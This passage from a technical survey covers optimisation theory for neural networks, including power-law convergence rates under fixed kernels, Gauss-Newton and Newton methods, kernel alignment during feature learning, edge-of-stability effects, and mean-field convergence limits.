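Estimating each step from a small batch of examples adds noise to every mode. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, analysed this noise for squared loss with fixed features and power-law exponents. They measure training time by the sum of the step sizes, so t has the same meaning as in gradient flow. If the model uses M features and sees each example only once, the expected loss above the unavoidable label noise is, up to constants,

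M^(−κ) + t^(−κ/ν) + accumulated noise.

The first term is the error that M features cannot represent, and the second is the power law for training without noise. The third adds up the disturbances from all earlier steps. A disturbance contributes an amount proportional to λₙ² to the loss in mode n, so its total beyond mode n falls as n^(1−2ν). Putting 2ν − 1 in place of κ in the earlier argument shows that the disturbance fades as

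t^(−(2−1/ν)).

For ν = 2 this is t^(−3/2). The effect of the noise also decays as a power law, because part of each disturbance falls on modes with small eigenvalues.

With noisy labels and a constant step size, new noise keeps entering the updates as the effect of earlier noise fades, so the loss levels off at a value proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. A smaller step lowers this value, but the same number of examples then provides less training time. When Li and colleagues choose the best constant step for D examples, the excess loss falls as D^(−κ/(κ+ν)). For ν = 2 and κ = 1 this is D^(−1/3), so reducing the excess loss tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples.

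Many language-model developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the step size at the start, holds it constant for most of training and reduces it near the end. The long constant phase lets the network learn slow modes, and the final reduction removes much of the noise. For κ < ν − 1, Li and colleagues find that the loss falls as D^(−κ/ν), the same rate as without noise. For larger κ, label noise limits the rate to D^(−κ/(κ + 1)), apart from logarithmic factors. With ν = 2 and κ = 1, both formulas give D^(−1/2), so a tenfold lower loss takes about a hundred times as many examples.

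Averaging the weights over all of training can have a similar effect. Nitanda and Suzuki proved a rate of D^(−κ/(κ+1)) for averaged stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size when κ is roughly between ν and 2ν. No method can guarantee a better exponent under the same conditions on the target and the kernel.

Without label noise, the random errors in the gradient shrink along with the residual. In Li and colleagues' formula, this noise leaves the exponent κ/ν unchanged if κ/ν is below 2 − 1/ν and the step size is small enough. De Sa and colleagues likewise find that the exponents of the deterministic theory carry over to stochastic gradient descent. The order of the examples affects the constants. For Gaussian data with no preferred direction, they prove that shuffling the data once and reusing that order is better than drawing each example independently.

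*Corner Gradient Descent* (2025) similarly distinguishes the roles of the exponents. Without sampling noise, the rate depends only on the ratio κ/ν, which describes how the error is distributed over eigenvalue sizes. Sampling noise makes the rate depend on ν separately as well, so mini-batch training can produce different loss curves for the same ratio.

Researchers have also used these models to choose learning-rate schedules and predict loss curves. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) derives two kinds of optimal schedule, warmup-stable-decay and power-law decay of the step size. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) starts from an empirical formula for loss curves and shows that a similar one follows from noisy gradient descent on a quadratic loss with power-law curvature and noise. It justifies the quadratic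 loss as an approximation near a minimiser and describes the analysis as preliminary.

### Fixed-kernel models of scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas in which a network's loss falls as a power of its size, its data or the computation spent on training. Fixed-kernel models derive such formulas from ν and κ. The error that M features cannot represent falls as M^(−κ), while the error that remains after noise-free training on D examples falls as D^(−κ/ν). Computation is proportional to MD, because each example requires an amount of work proportional to M. Keeping the two errors equal requires M to grow as D^(1/ν), and the loss then falls as

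(computation)^(−κ/(1+ν)).

For ν = 2 and κ = 1, reducing the loss tenfold requires 10 times as many features, 100 times as many examples and 1,000 times as much computation. Li and colleagues also conclude that data should grow faster than model size. A smaller ν helps even for the same target, because the later modes then have larger eigenvalues.

Li and colleagues fitted their formula to the loss curves of language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and used it to predict other curves. A good fit does not show that these models had a fixed tangent kernel, because different pairs of ν and κ can give the same ratio, and feature learning can improve the exponents by changing the kernel during training. To find out whether small eigenvalues cause the slow part of the curve, we need to change their effect and see whether the slow modes speed up.

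### Dividing out the curvature

Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next, reduces the slowdown caused by small eigenvalues but does not remove it. Without noise and with a suitable schedule, it can learn a mode with eigenvalue λ in about 1/√λ steps instead of 1/λ. After t steps, it can have learned modes with eigenvalues down to order 1/t², so the loss can fall as t^(−2κ/ν). *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds for gradient descent, momentum and related methods, and finds them fairly accurate for neural networks too.

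The Gauss-Newton method goes further and divides each component of the gradient by its curvature. It replaces the network by its linear approximation and solves the resulting least-squares problem. When there are more parameters than data points, a full step is the smallest movement that removes the residual to first order:

z = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹u.

With small steps the residual obeys du/dt = −u, and every mode decays at rate 1. In practice the method usually adds a damping constant γ to the curvature, because dividing by a tiny eigenvalue can produce a huge step. The rate of a mode becomes

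λ/(γ + λ).

On the circle with γ = 10⁻⁴, damping has the following effect.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Time to 1%, gradient flow | Time to 1%, damped Gauss-Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.351 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 2,690 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 454,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 45 million | 4,550 |

The two methods measure time in different units, so only ratios within a column are meaningful. Frequencies 1 and 8 now take nearly the same time, instead of differing by a factor of 205. But the eigenvalue at frequency 1,000 is far below γ, and this mode still takes about a hundred times as long as frequency 100. With infinitely many modes and a fixed γ, the late part of the loss keeps the exponent κ/ν, because very small eigenvalues give rates close to λ/γ. To equalise all speeds on a growing data set, γ must shrink with the smallest eigenvalue.

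Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that for sufficiently wide networks, natural gradient descent with step size η reduces the squared error to at most (1 − η)^k times its initial value after k steps, whatever the kernel's eigenvalues are. Under squared loss, natural gradient descent is the same as the Gauss-Newton method. In the limit of infinite width, one step is enough to bring the training error to zero.

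Their theorem requires that the initial kernel matrix have no zero eigenvalue and that the Jacobian stay nearly constant over the region the parameters may cross. The size of this region is proportional to 1/√λmin, while the permitted change in the Jacobian is proportional to √λmin, so a small eigenvalue makes the linear approximation harder to justify, even though it no longer slows training. The Gauss-Newton method moves the parameters faster, but they still have to move further to remove an error in a mode with a small eigenvalue.

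Cayci found a similar trade-off for a damped version that trains only the hidden layer. If the damping is at most about a quarter of the initial kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−t). But for a given output scale, the width sufficient to guarantee this rate grows as the inverse square of that eigenvalue, so halving the eigenvalue quadruples the sufficient width.

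### The Newton neural tangent kernel

Newton's method uses the full Hessian, including the residual part, which can have negative eigenvalues. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano analyse a regularised version in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*. They divide the output of a two-layer network by N^p, with p strictly between ½ and 1, and add γ/N^(2p−1) to every eigenvalue of the Hessian.

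As the width N grows, the residual part becomes negligible and a fixed matrix, the Newton neural tangent kernel, determines how the error changes at each step. If H is the ordinary kernel operator at initialisation, the Newton kernel is H(γ + H)⁻¹, with eigenvalues λ/(γ + λ). In the infinite-width limit, the error falls exponentially with the number of steps, at nearly the same rate along every eigenvector when γ is much smaller than the smallest λ. With γ = 0, the infinitely wide network reaches zero training error in one step.

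At finite width γ cannot be zero. The theorem requires

γ ≥ constant × N^(−(1−p)),

which keeps the regularised Hessian positive definite even where the residual part curves downwards. The network must also be wide enough for its initial output to be small. Over a fixed number of steps, the gap between the network and its limit is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

N^(−(p−½)) + N^(−(1−p)) + (log n)/√N

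for n data points. The constant depends on γ and the number of steps. The best choice, p = ¾, gives a bound of order N^(−¼), so a guaranteed gap ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many neurons.

Riedl and colleagues tested the prediction of one-step convergence numerically, using tanh networks and only 16 data points. They found that the results supported it for wide networks with little regularisation. They set p = 0.52, for which the first term of the bound shrinks only as N^(−0.02), so the networks behaved much better than the theorem guarantees.

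Each Newton step solves a linear system with N(d + 2) unknowns, about a million for 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs. Because the residual part has a separate block for each neuron, an algebraic identity reduces this to one small system per neuron and a single n-by-n system. This is practical for 1,000 data points, but not for the billions of examples in a language model's training data.

The theorem also excludes ReLU activations and the mean-field scaling p = 1, where the required γ no longer shrinks with width. It covers only the training points, and each neuron's parameters barely move. The Hessian is constant in the limit, so the method does not show the accelerating convergence that Newton's method is known for near a minimum.

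Training the slow modes faster also fits more of the noise in the labels. In the earlier example of noisy labels of cos φ, gradient flow learned the target while fitting only 0.4% of the noise energy. An undamped Gauss-Newton method that learns 99% of every mode fits 98% of the noise energy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method generalises as well as gradient descent, but their proof covers training to convergence, not early stopping.

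### A test on language models

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) applied the Gauss-Newton method to transformers with 45 and 150 million parameters. Every run started after a short warm-up with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and used batches so large that enlarging them further would not reduce the number of steps. The full method reached the target loss in 54 steps, a version that ignored the interactions between layers took 78, and SOAP, an optimiser that approximates the curvature of each layer, took 292.

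The speed-up suggests that curvature accounts for much of the slowness of ordinary training, and that methods can remove this slowness without using the residual part of the Hessian. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (2025) compares such methods by separating the directions in which they rescale the gradient from the amount of rescaling. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so it can fully correct for the curvature only if the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix line up with individual parameters.

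Each of the 54 steps took a lot of computation, because Abreu and colleagues ran another optimiser many times within it to solve the least-squares problem approximately. They present the method as a tool for finding the limits of second-order training rather than a practical replacement. They measured the total loss, not how quickly each mode converged, and they recomputed the linear approximation at every step, so the tangent kernel could change as the models learned.

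## 2019 to 2026: what happens when the kernel changes during training

The fixed-kernel power laws use the kernel at the start of training, while the curvature at a solution comes from the kernel at the end. For the tiny network, the initial kernel gave a decay rate of 1 and the final kernel gave 2.24. The usefulness of each prediction depends on when the kernel changes and how much error is left by then.

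### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the case in which the loss falls a long way while the derivatives of the output barely change. They compare the relative change in the loss over one small gradient step with the relative change in the Jacobian. Under squared loss, training is lazy if the ratio

(size of the residual × size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

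is much smaller than 1 at the start. If the output of the tiny network has the scale α, the residual starts with size 1 and both derivatives have size α, so the ratio is 1/α.

This criterion also applies to models other than neural networks. Almost any smooth model whose output starts near zero becomes lazy if we multiply the output by a large enough constant. Width matters only through the scaling that comes with it, so wide networks are lazy under the 1/√N scaling but not under the 1/N scaling. Larger initial weights also make a ReLU network without biases lazier, provided that its initial output stays small.

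Chizat and colleagues doubted that lazy training explains the success of practical networks. They trained two-layer networks with 100 inputs to imitate a teacher with three neurons. The test error grew with width under the 1/√N scaling but stayed close to zero under the 1/N scaling. On CIFAR-10, widened convolutional networks reached test accuracies of 89.7% (VGG-11) and 91.0% (a ResNet) with ordinary training, but only 61.7% and 56.7% with lazy training. Older methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84%.

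Bad conditioning may also contribute to this gap, alongside the fixed kernel. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images correctly, although they had far more parameters than images. Chizat and colleagues attribute such poor fits to bad conditioning, meaning that much of the error lay in directions with small eigenvalues, where training barely reduced it. They also cite a linearised convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%. So part of the gap comes from these slow directions, and the rest from features that do not adapt to the data.

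*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that once the kernel is frozen, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its output evolves. A frozen-kernel theory cannot explain how a network learns useful internal features.

### How a target enlarges its own eigenvalue

A two-layer network without an activation function shows how the kernel adapts. Neuron j outputs aⱼwⱼ·x, and the network averages over a very large number of neurons. The inputs have d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is s(β·x), where β is a vector of length 1. The kernel is

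H(x,x′) = A(x·x′) + xᵀMx′,

where A is the average of a² and M is the average of wwᵀ. Larger output weights speed up every direction equally, while larger input weights speed up only the directions in which they point.

Let all the weights start with independent values of mean 0 and variance σ². The output is then zero at first, and it always has the form c(β·x), because nothing pushes it in any other direction. If B is the average of (w·β)², the eigenvalue is A + B in the target direction and A + σ² in all the others. Gradient flow gives

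dc/dt = (A + B)(s − c),
dA/dt = dB/dt = 2c(s − c).

As c rises towards s, A and B grow, which increases A + B and makes c rise faster. The equations imply that A = B = √(σ⁴ + c²), so the eigenvalue in the target direction rises from 2σ² to 2√(σ⁴ + s²).

With s = 1 and σ² = 10, this eigenvalue rises from 20 to 20.1, so training is lazy. With σ² = 0.001 it rises a thousandfold:

| Time | Eigenvalue, target direction | Eigenvalue, other directions | Loss remaining |
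|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0048 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.028 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 6 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.015% |

The initial kernel predicts that the loss will take about 1,150 time units to fall to 1% of its starting value, but it actually takes 4.9. The kernel at the solution correctly predicts a final decay rate of 2 but does not account for the slow start.

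### Alignment before the loss falls

By time 2, the kernel's eigenvalue in the target direction is already nearly twice that in the other directions, although 95% of the loss remains. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, called this silent alignment. In the two-layer linear network, the kernel aligns with the target within a time of order 1/s, whatever the size of the initial weights. The loss falls later, at about time ln(2s/σ²)/(2s). For s = 1, reducing σ² by a factor of 100 delays the fall by 2.3 time units but barely changes the alignment time.

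After the alignment, the kernel mostly grows in overall size, which changes how fast the residual moves along its path but not the path itself. The network therefore ends up with the same function as if it had trained with the final kernel from the start, apart from a small error due to the initial weights. So a network can learn features and still compute a function described by a fixed kernel, the final one.

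To measure alignment, researchers often use the kernel-target alignment,

⟨y,Hy⟩ / (‖y‖²‖H‖),

where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It equals 1 if the only non-zero eigenvalue belongs to the target. In the linear example with d = 10 and small initial weights, it rises from 0.32 to 0.55. It cannot rise further because the output weights also enlarge the other eigenvalues. In a linear network with L layers, the target's eigenvalue ends up L times as large as the others, so deeper networks align more strongly.

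Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones. They first whitened the images, transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. The alignment settled at about time 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel began to change only at about time 300. The final kernel predicted the network's outputs on test images well, but the initial kernel did not. A larger convolutional network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

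The effect is weaker on real images because they vary much more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the kernel of the linear network first aligns with Σβ, not β. For two inputs with variances 4 and 1 and a target β along (1, 1), the early direction is (4, 1), which is 31° away. The kernel must later turn toward β while the loss is already falling. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of whitening, the final kernel matched the network less well when the variances were more unequal, but even without whitening it matched much better than the initial kernel.

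### Tracking the kernels of image networks

In deep networks, most of the change in the kernel's shape comes early. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a convolutional network, over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as 1 minus their normalised inner product. The kernel changed quickly for two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, roughly constant speed. The slowdown also occurred at a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in step size during training cannot explain it.

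The same few epochs determined which region of low loss the network would reach. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. When they made the copies in the first epochs, the straight line between the copies' final weights crossed a barrier of high error, but the barrier almost disappeared when they made the copies later.

This distance ignores the overall size of the kernel, which affects the speed of training. In the linear example, the eigenvalues grow more than thirtyfold after the kernel has almost reached its final shape. The decay rates can therefore still be changing when the kernel distance is small.

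Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, tested how useful the changed kernel is. He trained networks with about 100,000 parameters to distinguish pairs of classes, such as the digits 3 and 8 or cats and dogs. At various points in training he computed the kernel and used it in a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. On cats and dogs, a convolutional network's kernel was much better after a few epochs of training than at initialization. For a long time the support vector machine was also more accurate than the network that had supplied its kernel, but the network eventually caught up. Long concluded that the network learns the kernel first and the classifier later.

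The improvement depends on the task. On the MNIST pairs, the convolutional network's initial kernel was already good and training improved it little, whereas training greatly improved the kernels of fully connected networks. Long also found that larger learning rates generally gave better kernels for the same final training loss.

### Outliers and heavy tails

A network can learn features while nearly all of its kernel's eigenvalues barely change, because one new large eigenvalue can account for most of the learning. Wang, Engel and colleagues, in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023), trained the same two-layer network from the same initial weights with different optimisers and step sizes. The network had 1,500 neurons and learned from 2,000 random inputs with 1,000 coordinates each. The target depended mainly on a single direction of the input.

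| Training method | Step size | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient descent | 5.0 | unchanged | 0.364 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.369 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | one outlier | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.211 |
| Fixed initial kernel | – | unchanged | 0.319 |

With a small step size, the network did slightly worse than the fixed kernel. Above a threshold step size, an outlier eigenvalue appeared, and its eigenvector aligned with the training labels. Adam pushed many eigenvalues out of the original range, giving a heavy-tailed spectrum.

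Wang and colleagues proved that the bulk of the spectrum stays the same under full gradient descent if the network is wide enough relative to the number of inputs and only the first layer learns. Their theorem allows a few outliers. In a small convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the spectrum stayed nearly the same under gradient descent, which reached 79% test accuracy. The spectrum developed a heavier tail under stochastic gradient descent, which reached 84%, and under Adam, which reached 86.4%.

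A heavy tail helps a network predict when the tail's eigenvectors contain the features that the target depends on, but a heavy tail alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues produced one artificially by drawing the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which often gives extreme values, and a network whose trained weights were heavy-tailed still predicted worse than a constant.

### Faster power laws

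Since a growing kernel speeds up learning, it might also change the power law of the loss. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, found that this depends on how hard the target is for the initial kernel. Write p for the loss exponent κ/ν under a fixed kernel. If p is below 1, feature learning changes it to

2p/(1 + p).

If p is above 1, the exponent stays the same.

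| Exponent, fixed kernel | Exponent, feature learning | Extra time for a tenfold lower loss, fixed kernel | Extra time, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 100,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 100 times | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |

Below the limit p = 1, the squared distance ⟨u,H⁻¹u⟩ that the weights must move to remove the initial error to first order is infinite. The weights must therefore keep growing as the network learns more modes, and the kernel grows with them.

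A rough calculation with the linear network gives the new exponent. Let τ be the training time weighted by the size of the kernel, so that the network has learned the modes with eigenvalues above about 1/τ. The squared length of the learned weight vector is the sum of (starting error)²/λ over these modes, which grows as τ^(1−p). Once the initial weights no longer matter, the size of the kernel is proportional to the length of this vector, just as A was close to c before. So

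dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−p)/2), which gives τ ∝ t^(2/(1+p)).

The loss falls as τ^(−p), or t^(−2p/(1+p)). For p above 1, the vector approaches a finite length, the kernel stops growing, and only the constant in front of the power law changes.

Feature learning also changes how best to divide computation between model size and training time. If ν = 2, κ = 1, and the main errors come from limited model size and training time, reducing the loss tenfold takes about 320 times as much computation with feature learning, compared with 1,000 times as much with a fixed kernel. A larger share of the extra computation should go into model size than with a fixed kernel.

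Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula for a linear network whose inputs are the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel. Training can reweight these features but cannot create new ones outside their span. They also trained ordinary fully connected networks on functions on the circle and convolutional networks on images, and reported that the exponent improved for hard targets but not for easy ones. Real data sets usually have hard targets. The formula requires only the initial kernel's spectrum and the target's components, so the initial kernel can help predict training even when the kernel changes.

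### Large steps and the edge of stability

The kernel also changes because gradient descent takes finite steps, an effect that gradient flow leaves out. As in linear least squares, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that in standard networks this eigenvalue rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around it, which they called the edge of stability (reviewed in Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025, *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*). Under squared loss, the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel behaves in nearly the same way.

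When the kernel's eigenvalue is above 2/η, the error grows, but in a network the growing error also changes the kernel. If all the neurons of the tiny network start at (2, 0.45), the output is 0.9x and the kernel's eigenvalue is 4.20. Gradient flow would lead to a solution with eigenvalue 4.29. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 cannot settle there, because 2/η is 4. Its error changes sign at every step and grows in size from 0.10 to 0.27 in ten steps. The error then shrinks, and the network settles at a different solution, whose eigenvalue is about 3.7.

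The eigenvalue falls because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is the current error. This factor is below 1 whether r is positive or negative, so the oscillation brings a and b closer in size, which lowers a² + b². Under gradient flow, a² − b² would stay constant. Lewkowycz and colleagues described a similar drop in wide networks in 2020 and called it the catapult mechanism.

In larger networks, further training usually raises the top eigenvalue again, and the cycle repeats. Jiang and colleagues found that the kernel aligns with the target mainly while the top eigenvalue is falling. They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while the top eigenvalue fell, and changed by between −0.0014 and 0.0003 per step while the eigenvalue rose. Larger step sizes also gave a higher final alignment at roughly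 the same training loss.

For a two-layer linear network, they traced this to the two parts of the kernel. The first is the inner product of the inputs times the squared size of the output weights. The second comes from the learned input weights and points towards the target. If the data have one dominant direction, the oscillation shrinks the first part, while the second grows because of a term proportional to η² that gradient flow does not have. The analysis assumes that only one direction oscillates and that the weights have already taken a simple form.

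Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the falling eigenvalue causes the alignment. They used central flow, a smooth equation that follows the average path of gradient descent through the oscillations. It equals gradient flow plus a penalty on high curvature. At three points along this path, they removed the penalty and continued with plain gradient flow, and the alignment was lower each time. Since the penalty was the only difference, this is stronger evidence of causation than the matching timing alone.

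Mini-batch training is less regular, and the top eigenvalue may not settle at a predictable value. But Jiang and colleagues found that larger step sizes still increased the alignment with batches of 256 and 1,024 examples.

The eigenvalues of the kernel at a solution therefore also show whether gradient descent with a given step size can stay there.

### Transformers

Measurements in transformers are fewer and smaller. Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer vision transformer on the same CIFAR-10 images. Its alignment rose in steps, one each time the top eigenvalue fell. They also fine-tuned BERT-small, a small language model, on 1,024 film reviews, and larger learning rates again gave stronger alignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT model on tweets, but measured only the conjugate kernel because the tangent kernel was too big to compute. The conjugate kernel's largest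 eigenvalue fell and then rose, while its leading eigenvector aligned more closely with the new labels.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports that the kernel of a vision transformer changed sharply in the first 50 epochs of an 800-epoch run and hardly at all after about epoch 200. The measurement used only ten training examples, and a ten-by-ten matrix gives little information about the small eigenvalues of the kernel on the full data set. The result is therefore evidence that the kernel changes shape early, but not that the decay rates stay fixed afterward.

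*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer decoder stays stable during fine-tuning if the network is wide enough. This does not contradict the BERT measurements, which concern networks of fixed width and, in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, deliberately large steps.

### Whether a kernel describes late training

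Fort and colleagues tested the kernel view by replacing the network with its linear approximation partway through training, which fixed the kernel from then on. When they switched after three or four epochs of ordinary training, the linear model's error was at least three times lower than that of one built on the initial kernel. When they switched somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, it matched the final accuracy of the network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

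They also continued training the full network from the same points with a very small learning rate. After the first few epochs, this gave about the same error as the linear model, while ordinary training with large steps continued to do better until much later. So from early on, the current kernel describes what small steps would achieve, but large steps continue to improve the kernel. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest one way this happens.

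The kernel also changes with the amount of training data. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) took kernels from networks trained on different numbers of examples. A kernel from a network trained on n examples, fitted to the same n examples, was almost as accurate as the network. But the kernels continued to improve as n grew, so no single kernel could reproduce how the network's error falls with more data.

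*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) gives clear evidence against using a late kernel to predict convergence speed. In its experiment with a ResNet of width 128 on CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of CIFAR-like images, the overall size of the kernel stayed roughly constant, but its top eigenfunction accounted for more and more of the task. The test loss fell faster than the power law calculated from the kernel at the end of training, so the change in the kernel's shape mattered well beyond the first epochs.

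These tests measure total loss or accuracy, usually while a substantial error remains. The equality between the kernel's eigenvalues and the curvature applies later in training, when the residual is close to zero. The neurons then move little, unless they must still move far to fit the slow modes. To test the predicted rates, one would compute the kernel at a late checkpoint, continue training with small steps, and compare the decay of each mode with its eigenvalue. Matching accuracies would not confirm these rates, because many different errors give the same accuracy.

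Even if the kernel changes during training, the loss falls exponentially as long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) extends this result to transformers. If the kernel of the attention layers is well conditioned, the loss satisfies a local Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, the same condition that gave exponential rates for solutions made of a few neurons. Good conditioning is hard to guarantee before training, but researchers could check it numerically during training.

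## 2020 to 2026: convergence when the solution is a continuous distribution of neurons

When a network learns from a continuous range of inputs, the kernel's eigenvalues usually approach zero, and the speed of training depends on the target. For some targets, mean-field training is extremely slow.

### Targets that need ever larger weights

Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, proved a speed limit for inputs spread uniformly over a cube with d coordinates, where d is at least 3. They showed that there is a target, bounded by 1 and with slope at most 1, for which

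tᵖ L(t) is unbounded for every p > 4/(d − 2).

Here L is the population loss. The loss may fall quickly for a while, but it cannot sustain a power-law decay faster than t^(−4/(d−2)). The result holds for every activation function with bounded slope and for any number of neurons, even infinitely many. It also holds whether the network trains on the population loss or on a finite sample.

The proof shows that neurons move too slowly to fit some targets quickly. Their average squared speed equals the rate at which the loss falls, so its integral over training is at most L(0). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the root-mean-square distance they cover by time t is at most √(tL(0)), and the average squared size of their weights therefore grows at most in proportion to t. But some targets need large weights. For such a target, the lowest mean squared error achievable with average squared size at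 most B shrinks no faster than about B^(−4/(d−2)) as B grows. Substituting t for B shows that the error during training shrinks no faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)).

Smoother targets ease the limit without removing it. Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, proved that for some targets with r continuous derivatives, where r < d/2, the loss cannot keep to a power law faster than

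t^(−4r/(d−2r)).

For r = 1, this is the exponent of Wojtowytsch and E. The table gives the extra training time needed to reduce the loss tenfold if training is as fast as the limit allows.

| Coordinates d | Exponent, r = 1 | Extra time | Exponent, r = 2 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 times | 1.33 | 5.6 times |
| 42 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ times | 0.21 | 56,000 times |
| 102 | 0.04 | 10²⁵ times | 0.08 | 2 × 10¹² times |

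Both results concern the hardest target of each kind. To compare easy and hard targets, Wojtowytsch and E trained 1,500 ReLU neurons on 20,000 examples. One target was the difference between the distances to two opposite points, which an infinitely wide network with finite weights can represent exactly. Its loss fell at least as fast as about t^(−1.5) in every dimension they tried. The other target, built from the largest coordinate of the input, has no such representation, and its loss fell more slowly as the dimension grew. With only 4,000 examples in 250 dimensions, the training loss for this target fell quickly while the population loss rose.

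Wojtowytsch and E attribute the slow training to the lack of a minimiser. For the hard targets, no distribution of neurons with finite average squared weights reaches zero error, so the weights must keep growing. Similarly, gradient flow on the function x^(−a), whose minimum is at infinity, reduces the function's value only as t^(−a/(a+2)), which is very slow when a is small. They conclude that a convergence proof for mean-field training must either assume that a minimiser exists or allow for slow rates in high dimension.

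### Waves on a torus

Chizat and colleagues assume that the loss has a minimiser with a smooth density ρ*. The loss is then exactly the quadratic form of the neuron kernel U applied to ρ − ρ*. In their model problem, the neurons move on a d-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite faces are joined. A wave with frequency vector k is then an eigenfunction of U with eigenvalue (2π|k|)^(−2s).

The decay rates near a uniform solution, already quoted in the comparison of the three kernels, follow in three lines. Let ρ* = 1 and ρ = 1 + σ, where σ is small and averages to zero. The transport equation is

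∂σ/∂t = ∇·((1 + σ)∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ) = ∫ U(θ,θ′) σ(θ′) dθ′.

Since Ψ is proportional to σ, the product σ∇Ψ is of second order, and dropping it leaves ∂σ/∂t = ΔΨ, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. For a wave σ = c·cos(2πk·θ), the kernel gives Ψ = (2π|k|)^(−2s)σ. Differentiating twice multiplies this by −(2π|k|)², so

dc/dt = −(2π|k|)^(2−2s) c.

These decay rates are the non-zero eigenvalues of the tangent kernel at the uniform solution. The factor (2π|k|)² comes from movement.

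All waves decay at rate 1 when s = 1, while for larger s the rates approach zero as the frequency grows.

### One exponential rate when s = 1

For s = 1, U is the kernel of electrostatics. The neurons repel each other like equal charges, and the target density attracts them like a fixed background of opposite charge. Convergence is then global. If we follow one neuron as it moves, the density around it obeys

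dρ/dt = ρ(ρ* − ρ),

where ρ* is the target density at the neuron's current position. The density falls where it exceeds the target and rises where it is too low. It therefore always stays between the lowest and highest values that the starting and target densities take.

Suppose both densities are at least α > 0 everywhere. The loss falls at the rate ∫|∇Ψ|²ρ, which is at least α∫|∇Ψ|². For s = 1 this integral equals 2L, so

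L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2αt).

This is a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality again, but it now holds however far the neurons start from the solution.

If the starting density also has holes, Chizat and colleagues still prove exponential convergence, at a quarter of the previous rate. This requires the target density to be at least α, in which case the region where the neurons are sparser than α/2 shrinks exponentially. But where the target itself has a hole (ρ* = 0), the equation becomes dρ/dt = −ρ², whose solution falls only as 1/t. In their simulations with such targets, the loss no longer fell exponentially.

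### Power laws when s is larger

For s > 1 the proof needs the loss, its rate of decrease and the roughness of the error. Let σₖ be the amplitude of wave k in ρ − ρ*, suitably normalised. Then

2L = Σ (2π|k|)^(−2s) σₖ²,
D = ∫|∇Ψ|² = Σ (2π|k|)^(2−4s) σₖ²,
R = Σ (2π|k|)^(2γ) σₖ².

The loss falls at a rate of at least D times the lowest density. R is finite if the error has γ square-integrable derivatives, and R gives the most weight to short waves.

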